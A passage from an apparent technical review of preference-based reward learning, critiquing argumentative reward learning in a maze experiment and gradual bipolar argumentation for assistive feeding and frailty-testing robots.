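where the sum covers every comparison and τ₁ is the trajectory the person preferred. With totals of 3 and 2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person preferred the first trajectory and 1.31 if they preferred the second. An ordinary reinforcement learner then uses the predicted rewards as its reward.

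Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for each task. Each comparison took 3–5 seconds, so a task needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, the model treats 10% of answers as random. People could also answer that they were unable to compare two clips, but the system discarded those pairs, so the data contained no record of preferential gaps.

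The formula assumes that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes evidence against this from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which found that *regret* predicts people's choices better. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not acting as well as it could. Suppose one agent starts beside its goal and wanders off, while another starts far away and heads straight for it. The first may collect more reward, but the second has less regret, and many people would say it behaved better. The difference matters for Ward and colleagues' experiment because its trajectories start from random places.

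### The six steps

Argumentative reward learning works as follows:

1. An agent with an untrained policy produces a set of trajectories.
2. Each trajectory becomes an argument. Two trajectories attack each other if they are dissimilar, meaning that at some time step their positions are more than a distance δ apart.
3. A person compares some of the pairs that attack each other.
4. A program finds the preferred extensions, ranks them using the person's answers, and turns this ranking into preferences between trajectories.
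5. The reward model trains on these preferences.
6. A reinforcement learner trains a policy on the reward model.

The trained policy can then produce new trajectories for another round. Ward and colleagues interpret an attack as a disagreement about the correct behaviour. Asking the person only about attacking pairs means they never have to choose between two trajectories that look almost the same.

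The fourth step extends the labels by ranking the extensions. To compare two extensions, the program counts how often the person preferred a trajectory from the first to one from the second, and how often the reverse. The extension with more wins ranks higher. Each trajectory then takes the rank of its highest-ranked extension, so τ₁ is preferred to τ₂ if some extension containing τ₁ ranks above every extension containing τ₂.

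Each preference cancels the less preferred trajectory's attack, and the remaining attacks become the training labels. All the attacks are mutual, so the program gets the same result with any of the four reduction rules. Two trajectories that attack each other never share an extension, so their best extensions are different. If the ranking has no ties, every conflicting pair gets a label, including pairs the person didn't compare.

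Once the preferences are in place, the program does not compute which trajectories are acceptable. It uses argumentation only to form the groups, and the reward model handles the remaining steps.

### Four routes past a vase

Suppose a robot carries a tray past a vase. Routes A, B and C pass 30, 20 and 10 cm from the vase, and D is a detour that stays 60 cm away. Two routes attack each other if these distances differ by more than 15 cm. A therefore resembles B, B resembles C, and every other pair conflicts. The preferred extensions are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}.

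The person prefers A to D, A to C, and D to C. These answers rank the extensions:

- {A, B} beats {D} by one win to none, because of A over D.
- {A, B} beats {B, C} by one win to none, because of A over C.
- {D} beats {B, C} by one win to none, because of D over C.

The order is {A, B}, {D}, {B, C}. B's best extension is {A, B}, which ranks above {D}, so the program adds the label "B over D", which the person never stated. The rule also places B above C, but those two routes do not attack each other, so the program adds no training label for them.

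The new label is right for someone who wants a short route and thinks 20 cm is enough room. But the person may instead think that anything closer than 25 cm puts the vase at risk. They would then dislike both B and C for coming too close, and their full order would be A, D, B, C. All three of their answers fit this order, but the new label is wrong.

Asking about B and D directly does not solve the problem. If the person says they prefer D, {A, B} and {D} have one win each, so neither ranks higher. Under Ward and colleagues' definitions, the program then loses the correct label "A over D" along with the mistaken one. Both attacks between A and D remain, so the reward model trains on two opposite labels, which push the totals for A and D closer together.

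No ranking of the three extensions can produce the order A, D, B, C. The only extension that contains A also contains B, and the same is true of C, so B always ranks at least as high as both. The method ranks an in-between trajectory by the best extension it belongs to, even when the person objects to its resemblance to trajectories in another.

### Preferred extensions as groups of similar trajectories

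When all attacks are mutual, every argument attacks its attackers. Any conflict-free set therefore defends all its members and is admissible. The preferred extensions are the conflict-free sets to which no other argument can be added without creating a conflict. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) includes a proof.

In Ward and colleagues' framework, a set is conflict-free if all its members resemble one another. A preferred extension is therefore a group of mutually similar trajectories that no other trajectory could join. It is "largest" only in the sense that nothing can be added, so {D} qualifies with one member. A 2005 theorem of Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis, restated in *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020), implies that these groups are also the stable extensions. The grounded extension would be useless here because it contains only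 trajectories that conflict with nothing, and in the vase example there are none.

The argumentation step is therefore a form of clustering in which clusters can overlap. The groups are what graph theory calls the *maximal independent sets* of the attack graph, as *On the preferred extensions of argumentation frameworks* (2022) notes, and there can be a huge number of them. Suppose the trajectories come in triples, and each trajectory conflicts with the other two in its triple but resembles all the rest. Each group then contains exactly one trajectory from every triple, so thirty trajectories give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, and sixty give about 3.5 billion. Real trajectories usually fall into more orderly clusters, but the number of groups can still grow much faster than the number of trajectories.

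### Problems in ranking the groups

Counting wins between groups can produce a cycle even if the person is perfectly consistent. For example, suppose the person always prefers the higher-numbered of two trajectories, and trajectories 1 to 9 are grouped as {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. If the person compares every pair from different groups, the first group beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine comparisons.

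Ward and colleagues sort the groups by *binary insertion*, which places each new group by comparing it with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the comparisons form a cycle, the method still returns a list, but the order depends on which groups it compares first.

The count can also reverse some of the person's answers. If {2, 4, 9} ranks above {1, 6, 8}, the program labels trajectory 2 as better than trajectory 8, although the person said the opposite, and it reverses three of their other answers too. This could help when one answer was a mistake, since the other eight would outweigh it. However, the program cannot distinguish a mistake from a real difference between members of a group.

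With few labels, ties are likely to be common. Ward and colleagues' maze had 4,115 conflicting pairs, of which the person compared only 100 or 200. Two separate groups of five trajectories have up to 25 conflicting pairs between them. If 100 labels were spread at random, two such groups would have no label between them more than half the time. Every conflicting pair ended up with a label, so the program must have broken these ties, but Ward and colleagues do not explain how. They also do not discuss cycles.

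They also ran a version with synthetic preferences, which a program computed from the true reward. They ranked each group by the sum of its members' returns, which can favour large groups. For example, five trajectories that earn 6 each (a sum of 30) would all rank above both trajectories in a group of two that earn 12 each (a sum of 24). Ranking groups by their average return would avoid this.

### The maze

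Ward and colleagues tested the method on a simulated maze, a square with sides of length 1 and randomly placed walls. The agent moves up, down, left or right in steps of 0.02. The true reward took about ten hours to design. It is 1 within 0.3 of the goal and (1 − d)² elsewhere, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bumping into a wall outside the goal area reduces the reward by 0.1.

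Ward and colleagues generated 100 trajectories of length 20 from random starting points and set δ to 0.2. This produced 8,230 attacks, two for each of the 4,115 conflicting pairs. The other 835 of the 4,950 possible pairs were similar. They do not report how many preferred extensions there were or how long it took to find them. A graph with 835 similar pairs could in principle have over 4 million preferred extensions, if they were arranged in threes as above.

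The groups in this maze probably correspond to places more than to ways of behaving. Two trajectories that start more than 0.2 apart conflict from the first time step, and an agent can move at most 0.38 between the first and last of its 20 states. Ranking the groups therefore largely means ranking areas of the maze. This may be why the ranking helped, since the extra labels give the reward model information about areas that few of the person's answers covered. But the similarity measure ignores walls, so two trajectories on opposite sides of a thin wall can belong to the same group even though one has much further to go.

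A person watched videos of two agents moving through the maze at the same time and chose between them. The table compares reward models trained with and without generalised labels. Accuracy is the proportion of test preferences that the model predicted correctly, and distance is how far the policy ended up from the goal after 15 minutes of training, averaged over three runs.

| Source of labels | Accuracy, not generalised | Accuracy, generalised | Distance, not generalised | Distance, generalised |
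|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human comparisons | 0.798 | 0.847 | 0.969 | 0.689 |
| 200 human comparisons | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.499 |
| 4,115 synthetic preferences | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Iterative learning | not reported | not reported | 0.762 | 0.969 |

With 100 comparisons, generalising the labels raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The policy trained without generalised labels just moved downwards, because the reward model had learned to reward downward moves near the starting point. With 200 comparisons, accuracy was the same with or without generalising, but the policy trained on generalised labels finished much closer to the goal.

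Distance is a poor measure of success in a maze. The way to the goal may first lead away from it, and an agent stuck in a dead end beside the goal gets a good score. The policy trained on the true reward, the one the designers wanted, finished at a distance of 0.646, so by this measure it did worse than the policy trained on the 200 generalised comparisons. Ward and colleagues warn about this and sort the runs into good and bad according to whether the agent "moves meaningfully through the maze", but they give no exact criterion. All the average distances from the goal are above 0.3. Better measures would be the proportion of runs that reach the goal or the length of the shortest walkable route left at the end.

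### How much the accuracy figures show

Ward and colleagues trained each reward model only once. The three runs repeated only the policy training, so the spread they report does not include the effect of a different sample of comparisons or a different initialization of the reward model. They also do not give the size of the test set or say whether its labels came from people. The improvement from 0.798 to 0.847 would be about one standard error with 100 test pairs, and could easily be chance, but nearly three standard errors with 1,000. They do not report how many people gave the comparisons, so it is unclear whether the results reflect one person's preferences or several people's.

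With synthetic preferences, accuracy rose from 0.895 to 0.954 with generalisation, which is puzzling. Both models trained on 4,115 labels, so there was no small sample to extend. Without generalisation, each label followed the true reward exactly, so ranking whole groups could only keep these labels or replace them with wrong ones. The grouped labels may have been easier for the network to learn, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. The test labels may also have been based on groups, which would favour the generalised model.

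In the iterative setting, the agent produced new trajectories after each round of training, and generalising made the policy worse. The policy finished at a distance of 0.969, the same as the policy that only moved downwards. Ward and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. It may be because all the trajectories in this setting started from the same place. Short trajectories would rarely get 0.2 apart, so there would be few conflicts to ask about. As the policy improved, the useful differences would also be between similar trajectories, which the method never compares. The version with generalisation trained on 773 preferences and the version without it on 131, so a shortage of labels is not the whole explanation.

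The experiment also lacks a comparison with plain clustering. One could group the trajectories with a standard algorithm, rank the clusters by the same counts and label every pair from different clusters. This would also extend 100 comparisons to thousands, without having to list every preferred extension. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from assuming that similar trajectories deserve similar judgements, and the argumentation framework would add nothing to accuracy.

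Even a clear gain in accuracy would not guarantee better behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three tasks. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of test preferences correctly, but the policy trained on it learned to fold the arm up and spin, and succeeded in only 10% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%.

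In another task, a robot fed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back was usually an improvement. The reward model learned to reward this without limit, and the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Generalising labels among the same trajectories would not have corrected the error, because few or none of them went behind the head.

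### Other ways to stretch a few answers

Some labels can follow from the person's answers without any assumption about similarity. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) also use binary insertion in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, but they sort individual clips and a person answers each comparison. If the person's preferences are transitive and they prefer a new clip to the fifth-best in the list, they also prefer it to the sixth, the seventh and so on. Each answer yielded about 11 labelled pairs on average. Ward and colleagues got 41 per answer from 100 comparisons, but their labels also assume that similar trajectories are equally good.

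Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the lists separately. On a simulated task of closing a box, with 500 answers from a program standing in for a person, the standard method succeeded 10% of the time. Adding ranked lists raised this to 23%. Replacing exp(R̂) in the probability formula with the total reward gave 11%, and making both changes gave 52%. Ward and colleagues' experiment has no such breakdown. But ranked lists assume that a person can place any two clips in order or call them equal, which someone with a preferential gap cannot do.

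Another approach uses the reward model itself to label new pairs. *SURF* (2022) keeps these labels only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. A model that is confident but wrong, like the one for the feeding robot, could still reinforce its own mistake.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to Ward and colleagues' idea. It transfers preferences from labelled pairs of video clips to unlabelled ones using *optimal transport*, which matches two collections in a way that minimises the total difference between matched items. It infers the preference for an unlabelled pair from several labelled pairs at once, so it does not need to sort trajectories into groups.

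All methods that transfer labels by similarity need to measure it in a way that fits the person. Ward and colleagues use physical distance. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead showed people three trajectories, asked which two were most alike, and trained a network to place similar trajectories close together. In the vase example, someone who thinks anything under 25 cm is dangerous would probably say that B is like C and unlike A. The groups would then become {A}, {B, C} and {D}, and the same three answers would correctly imply that the person prefers D to B.

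In Bobu and colleagues' user study, this helped the robot learn people's preferences, but much less than in simulation. Some participants struggled to weigh features against each other when judging similarity. Their answers may therefore have depended partly on their own preferences, although the method aims to learn a measure of similarity that people with different preferences can share.

### Asking for the reason

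Ward and colleagues' framework does not represent the causes of preferences, though they criticise ordinary reward learning for not reasoning about those causes and so letting a model learn spurious patterns. An attack records only that two trajectories differ, not how they differ or whether the person cares about the difference. In the vase example, "this route is too close to the vase" could be an argument that attacks both B and C, but the framework allows only trajectories as arguments.

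Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for reasons directly. Their main example is foraging for mushrooms, each of which has six features, such as colour and smell. The reward is a weighted sum of the features' contributions. As well as asking which mushroom someone prefers, the system asks whose colour they prefer, whose smell, and so on. It applies the same probability formula to each feature and trains on

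(1 − β) × (loss for whole mushrooms) + β × (loss for features).

A weight β of 0.5 worked best.

The system also asks people which features mattered and treats the rest as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms and keep the label. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2) because of the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison. The system adds the label that (0, 2) is better than (10, 1). If five features are irrelevant, one answer can produce up to 31 new labels. Like Ward and colleagues' method, this turns a few answers into many labels, but it bases the new labels on the person's stated reason.

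In simulations, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, and the advantage was largest when only a few features mattered. Peng and colleagues then tested it on 36 people, in three groups of 12, who each answered 30 questions. Models trained on descriptions and feature preferences again did best. Participants who only answered the extra questions about features took longer than those who just compared mushrooms. Those who also described their reasons did not take significantly longer, but a moderate difference could have gone undetected with 12 people in each group.

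The participants worked from scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can explain a preference they have been told to hold, but not that they know the reasons for their own preferences. A feature that people don't mention may also matter a little, which would make some of the swapped labels wrong. Swapping is also harder for robots, because the features of a trajectory often depend on one another. For example, a route that passes further from the vase will usually be longer.

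Changing the environment can separate features that depend on one another. In *CRED* (2026), the robot chooses an environment as well as a pair of trajectories, so that it learns more about the person's priorities from each answer. If someone prefers D to B, the robot could ask again with the vase in a different place. A changed answer would suggest that the vase mattered more than the shape of the route.

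People can also give reasons in their own words. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person suggests an improvement to one aspect of a trajectory, such as "move farther from the stove". *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections, such as a nudge, with spoken explanations, because a nudge shows what to change but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds reasons to ordinary comparisons and uses a language model to turn the reasons into vectors for training.

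### Telling people what to look at

A robot can also choose its questions based on what it is unsure of. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a person's demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. The demonstrations may teach the robot to avoid the laptop but leave it unsure how far to stay from the other person. The robot keeps its estimates for the features it learned well and discards the rest. It then picks the comparisons that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the demonstrator which feature to focus on when answering.

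In simulations, discarding the unreliable estimates improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with a standard method of choosing comparisons. In a study of 12 people, discarding these estimates and giving explanations each helped significantly, and combining them helped more. But the researchers told the participants what the objectives were and told the robot which features were unclear. In practice, the robot would have to detect the unclear features itself and could make mistakes.

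To choose a route, the robot also needs to know how much a feature matters, not only that it matters. For the vase, it needs to know how long a detour the person would accept for a given amount of extra clearance. In the simulations with one unclear feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues think this is because the answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, but they did not significantly prefer them overall.

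### Do reasons add more than a simpler fix?

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control missing from Ward and colleagues' experiment. People compared 350 pairs of trajectories of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Nayak and colleagues also tried *regularisation*, here a penalty for predicted rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. The penalty requires no extra input from people.

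They then trained robots on a combination of the task's own reward and the learned one, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of successful runs and the percentage of comparisons in which the annotators preferred each method's trajectories:

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
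|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| All three | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Adding reasons to the comparisons improved results in all four columns, but adding the penalty instead improved them more in every column. Using reasons and the penalty together raised the success rate at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one, compared with the penalty alone. Part of the benefit from reasons may have come from making the network's predictions steadier rather than from what people said. The network predicts reasons and rewards through separate outputs, so ticking "safe clearance" does not directly make the predicted reward rise with clearance.

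Ward and colleagues' extra labels may have helped in the same way. Their ordinary reward model overfitted when trained on 100 comparisons, and a simple penalty might have reduced the overfitting without any groups or derived labels.

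## A feeding robot turns a user's ranking into argument strengths

The 2026 system by Civit and colleagues starts from a person's reasons, which Ward and colleagues' framework did not include. In it, a robot that feeds someone who cannot eat independently has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. The user ranks the arguments about the pace, a function turns the ranking into numerical strengths, and the robot picks the pace with the stronger case. The robot reasons from the ranking the user states and doesn't learn the user's preferences.

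The two paces are themselves arguments, and six others bear on them:

- a: Eating slowly is boring. This attacks "slow".
- b: Eating slowly does not cause stress. This supports "slow".
- c: The patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress. This supports b.
- d: Eating slowly leaves less time with a visiting niece. This attacks b and supports "fast".
- e: The patient wants to tell the niece something important, and doing so will be relaxing. This supports d.
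- f: Eating quickly carries a low risk of dysphagia (trouble swallowing). This attacks "fast".

### Support and strength

The feeding graph is a bipolar framework. *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2004) is an early discussion of this type. A *quantitative bipolar framework* also gives each argument a *base score* τ between 0 and 1, its strength before anything attacks or supports it. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that combines the base scores, attacks and supports into a final strength σ for each argument, also between 0 and 1.

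Civit and colleagues give two reasons for using strengths instead of accepting or rejecting arguments. First, every reduction has critics. Second, a robot needs one decision, but an accept-or-reject semantics can leave several options standing or none, as in the dinner example. Strengths can tie exactly, but they usually differ at least slightly, so one option ranks highest.

They compare three semantics. Two of them start from E, the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. In Nico Potyka's *quadratic energy* model,

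σ = τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive,

σ = τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

The *Euler-based* model uses

σ = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τ × exp(E)).

The third, *DF-QuAD*, comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. It combines supporters with strengths s₁, s₂, … into S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and attackers into A in the same way. S or A is 0 if there are none. Then

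σ = τ + (1 − τ)(S − A) if S is larger than A,

σ = τ − τ(A − S) otherwise.

With no attackers or supporters, all three return the base score. They differ a lot in how far other arguments can move it:

| | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Base score 0.9, one attacker of strength 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
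| Base score 0.9, one attacker of strength 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0 |

In DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces the strength of an unsupported argument to 0. The Euler-based model never lets attackers reduce an argument's strength below the square of its base score, so an argument with a base score of 0.9 keeps a strength of at least 0.81. Civit and colleagues therefore suggest DF-QuAD where the most preferred arguments should decide the outcome, as in some safety-critical tasks, and the Euler-based model where users regard some arguments as non-negotiable. They see quadratic energy as a compromise between the two.

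### Equal scores favour the fast pace

Suppose every base score is 0.5. The feeding graph has no cycles, so one can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work inwards. Under quadratic energy:

1. Arguments a, c, e and f keep their score of 0.5.
2. Argument d has one supporter, e, so E = 0.5 and E² / (1 + E²) = 0.2. Its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
3. For b, E = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which lowers its strength to 0.495.
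4. For "slow", E = 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, so its strength stays at 0.500 to three decimal places.
5. For "fast", E = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so its strength is 0.505.

The robot feeds the user quickly because the fast pace is stronger by 0.005, a difference that comes entirely from e. If the designers had written d and e as one argument with a base score of 0.5, both paces would have had a strength of 0.5. So whether a user with no preferences gets a tie or a fast meal depends on whether the designers count the niece's visit as one reason or two.

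### From a ranking to base scores

People find it hard to give each argument a number, so Civit and colleagues ask for an order. Two arguments can be tied (≃), one can be preferred to the other (≻), or one can be *much preferred* (≻≻). The last relation lets a user mark a large gap without putting a figure on it. In the main example, the user cares most about safety, much less about relaxation, and slightly less again about enjoyment:

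c ≃ f ≻≻ b ≃ e ≻ a ≃ d.

A *base score extraction function* turns such an order into base scores. Civit and colleagues set three axioms for it:

- *Preference coherence*: a preferred argument gets a higher score, and tied arguments get the same score.
- *Preference relation coherence*: if w ≻≻ x ≻ y ≃ z, the gap in score between w and x is larger than the gap between x and y, which is larger than the gap between y and z.
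- *Preference structure coherence*: orders with different structures get different scores.

If the order ranks every pair, the third axiom follows from the first, because anyone can read the order back from the scores.

Their first function works with distances from the top. The most preferred arguments have distance 1. Each ordinary step down adds δ, and each "much preferred" step adds Δ. If D is the distance of the least preferred arguments, an argument at distance d gets the score

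⊥ + (⊤ − ⊥) × (D − d) / (D − 1),

where ⊤ and ⊥ are the highest and lowest scores allowed. (The conference version prints ⊤ and ⊥ the wrong way round, which would give the least preferred arguments the highest scores.)

In the example, the user confirms that a "much preferred" step is three times as large as an ordinary one, so δ = 1 and Δ = 3. The distances are 1 for c and f, 4 for b and e, and 5 for a and d. With scores limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.8, b and e get 0.2 + 0.6 × (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.35. The "slow" and "fast" arguments always start at 0.5. The table compares the quadratic energy results with those for equal scores:

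| Argument | Equal: base score | Equal: strength | Ranked: base score | Ranked: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (avoid stress) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| f (swallowing risk) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| e (news for the niece) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| a (boredom) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| d (less time with the niece) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| b (no stress) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
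| Slow | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The robot now feeds slowly, as a cautious user would want. The user ranked the two safety arguments equally, but f affects the result much more than c does. Without f, "fast" would rise from 0.40 to 0.54, about the same as "slow". Without c, "slow" would fall only from 0.54 to 0.51, because c affects it through b. An argument's influence therefore depends on its place in the graph as well as on the user's ranking.

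Civit and colleagues also propose an optional property, *regularity*, which requires equal score gaps between neighbouring arguments in the order. As worded, it applies to all neighbouring pairs, so it contradicts the axiom that a "much preferred" gap must be larger than an ordinary one. In their proof, however, they compare only gaps of the same kind, and regularity is compatible with the axiom if it is read that way.

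"Much preferred" can also lose its meaning. If the user sorts the arguments into only two levels, the upper level gets ⊤ and the lower gets ⊥, whether the step between them is ordinary or large. The function always stretches the order over the whole range, so a large step shows up only next to a smaller one. A second function avoids this by using

(D − d + α) / (D − 1 + β),

where α and β are settings with 0 ≤ α ≤ β. With α = 1 and β = 2, an ordinary step between two levels gives scores of 0.67 and 0.33, and a step three times as large gives 0.8 and 0.2.

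Both functions need an order that includes every argument, so they can't represent a preferential gap. Civit and colleagues leave incomplete orders to future work. The scores also don't distinguish between two reasons for a low rank. A user who ranks the swallowing risk last may doubt that it is real, or may accept it to have more time with their niece. Bench-Capon kept facts separate from preferences by making every audience rank facts first, but here a user's ranking can lower the score of a medical risk as it can for any other argument.

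### Users whose meal depends on the formula

To see how often the choice of semantics matters, Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of a preference order and design settings for the feeding graph. They recorded which pace each semantics chose. Scores are "centred" when ⊤ and ⊥ are equally far from 0.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would give:

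| | Agreement, centred | Kappa, centred | Agreement, not centred | Kappa, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy and Euler-based | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Quadratic energy and DF-QuAD | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Euler-based and DF-QuAD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Even with centred scores, replacing quadratic energy with DF-QuAD changes the pace for about one generated profile in seven. In one such profile, the user ranks relaxation first, safety second and enjoyment last, with ordinary steps between them. If the scores range from 0.25 to 0.75, b and e get 0.75, c and f get 0.5, and a and d get 0.25. Slow is then stronger than fast under quadratic energy (0.60 against 0.50), but fast is stronger under DF-QuAD (0.66 against 0.63).

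The difference arises because e, which the user ranks highest, supports d, which they rank lowest. This support raises d from 0.25 to 0.52 under quadratic energy and to 0.81 under DF-QuAD. Civit and colleagues wonder whether it is realistic for the most preferred argument to support the least preferred one. The designers can also change the outcome by widening the range to 0.1–0.9, which switches DF-QuAD to slow, by 0.716 to 0.705. The user's ranking is the same in every case, and nobody asks them about formulas or ranges.

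The one-in-seven figure may not hold for real users, because no users took part and people's rankings are unlikely to be spread evenly over the possibilities. All three semantics chose slow in every safety-first example that Civit and colleagues report, so a group of cautious users might never notice the difference. There are only 4,683 ways to order six arguments with ties, or about 67,000 if each step in the ranking can be ordinary or large. For fixed settings, designers could check them all and have the robot ask the user directly whenever the semantics disagree.

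Agreement between formulas is also not evidence that any of them picks the pace a person would choose. Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) describe existing gradual semantics as weakly grounded in empirical data, and instead train one on 600 written debates to predict which side persuades. For the feeding robot, the obvious test is to let people rank the arguments, eat at both paces and say which they prefer. Civit and colleagues plan a user study. Canal, Torras and Alenyà already evaluated preferences with users in three assistive tasks, including feeding, in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*.

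Without a learning step, the robot also cannot detect a poor ranking. Even if a user asked it to slow down at every meal, it would start the next one at the pace the old ranking implies, until somebody changed the ranking or the settings. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a doctoral project that aims to let users influence decisions through feedback and to handle preferences that change over time.

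### Discounting the less preferred argument

An earlier method adjusts base scores taken from another source. *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a system that turns film reviews into a graph of features, such as acting, writing and individual actors. A feature's base score is higher when its reviews agree with one another. If a user prefers one feature to another, the method multiplies the less preferred feature's base score by a discount factor below 1.

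In their worked example, which had no participants, the user prefers Johnny Depp to Mia Wasikowska and the writing to the directing. The film's strength rose by 5% to 14% with a factor of 0.75 and by 16% to 39% with a factor of 0.25, depending on which of four semantics they used. These figures come from a version with enlarged base scores. With the system's original scores, typically about 0.05, the film's strength never rose by more than about 3%, so the user's preferences had almost no effect.

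Battaglia and colleagues require that an argument be weaker when the user prefers its attacker to its supporter than when the user prefers the supporter. They set no requirement for preferences between two attackers, but discounting still weakens the attacker the user ranks lower, without strengthening the other. As a result, stating any preference between two criticisms of a film makes the film look better.

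Battaglia and colleagues also allow preferences only between arguments that directly affect the same argument, because they doubt that users can meaningfully compare a feature with one of its own parts. The feeding robot's users, however, rank all six arguments in one list. The user whose pace depended on the formula had ranked e above d, the argument that e supports, which is a comparison that Battaglia and colleagues exclude.

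### When a caregiver and a patient disagree

A robot may also have to serve two people who want different things. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a robot that tests older adults for frailty, for example by checking their balance. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. Each gives reasons, and the robot adds arguments from its own observations, such as a risk of falling. Most of the reasons directly support one option and attack the other. The robot compares the options using quadratic energy.

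In one example, the caregiver has two reasons to repeat the test, and the patient has one reason not to, which is a lack of time. All base scores are 0.5. For "repeat", E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives it a strength of 0.6, against 0.4 for "do not repeat". Then the patient loses their balance, which supports the argument that there is a risk of falling and raises that argument's strength to 0.6. E for "repeat" falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the robot, without retraining, now decides against repeating the test by 0.505 to 0.495.

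Civit and colleagues then tried every combination of active arguments, again with all base scores at 0.5. The table gives the percentage of combinations that led to each decision:

| | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is against repeating | 128 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 6.2 |
| The same, without fall-risk arguments | 4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Patient is against repeating | 262,144 | 13.4 | 83.2 | 3.4 |
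| The same, without fall-risk arguments | 8,192 | 39.2 | 49.5 | 11.3 |

These results do not predict what would happen in a clinic, because any of four observations activates the fall-risk argument. It is therefore active in 15 of every 16 combinations, whereas many real patients may show none of the four. The ties are also exceptions to the claim that strengths always give a single decision. When each side has one equally strong reason, the robot has to break the tie in some other way, for example by asking for more arguments.

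The arguments came from sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and from observations of the tests. But Civit and colleagues did not test the robot's decisions with either group, so nobody knows whether a patient who lost such a dispute would find the result fair.

The scoring is likely to draw complaints. With equal base scores, the person who gives more reasons tends to win. If people set their own scores, the one who exaggerates wins. In another example, a busy caregiver rates their reason against repeating a test at 0.9 and the patient rates theirs for repeating it at 0.7, so the robot does not repeat the test. When the caregiver's schedule clears and they lower their score to 0.6, the decision reverses. A less honest caregiver could keep the original decision by leaving the score at 0.9. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a check for manipulation. They also warn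 that giving caregivers' health arguments higher scores because of their expertise could override the patient's autonomy.

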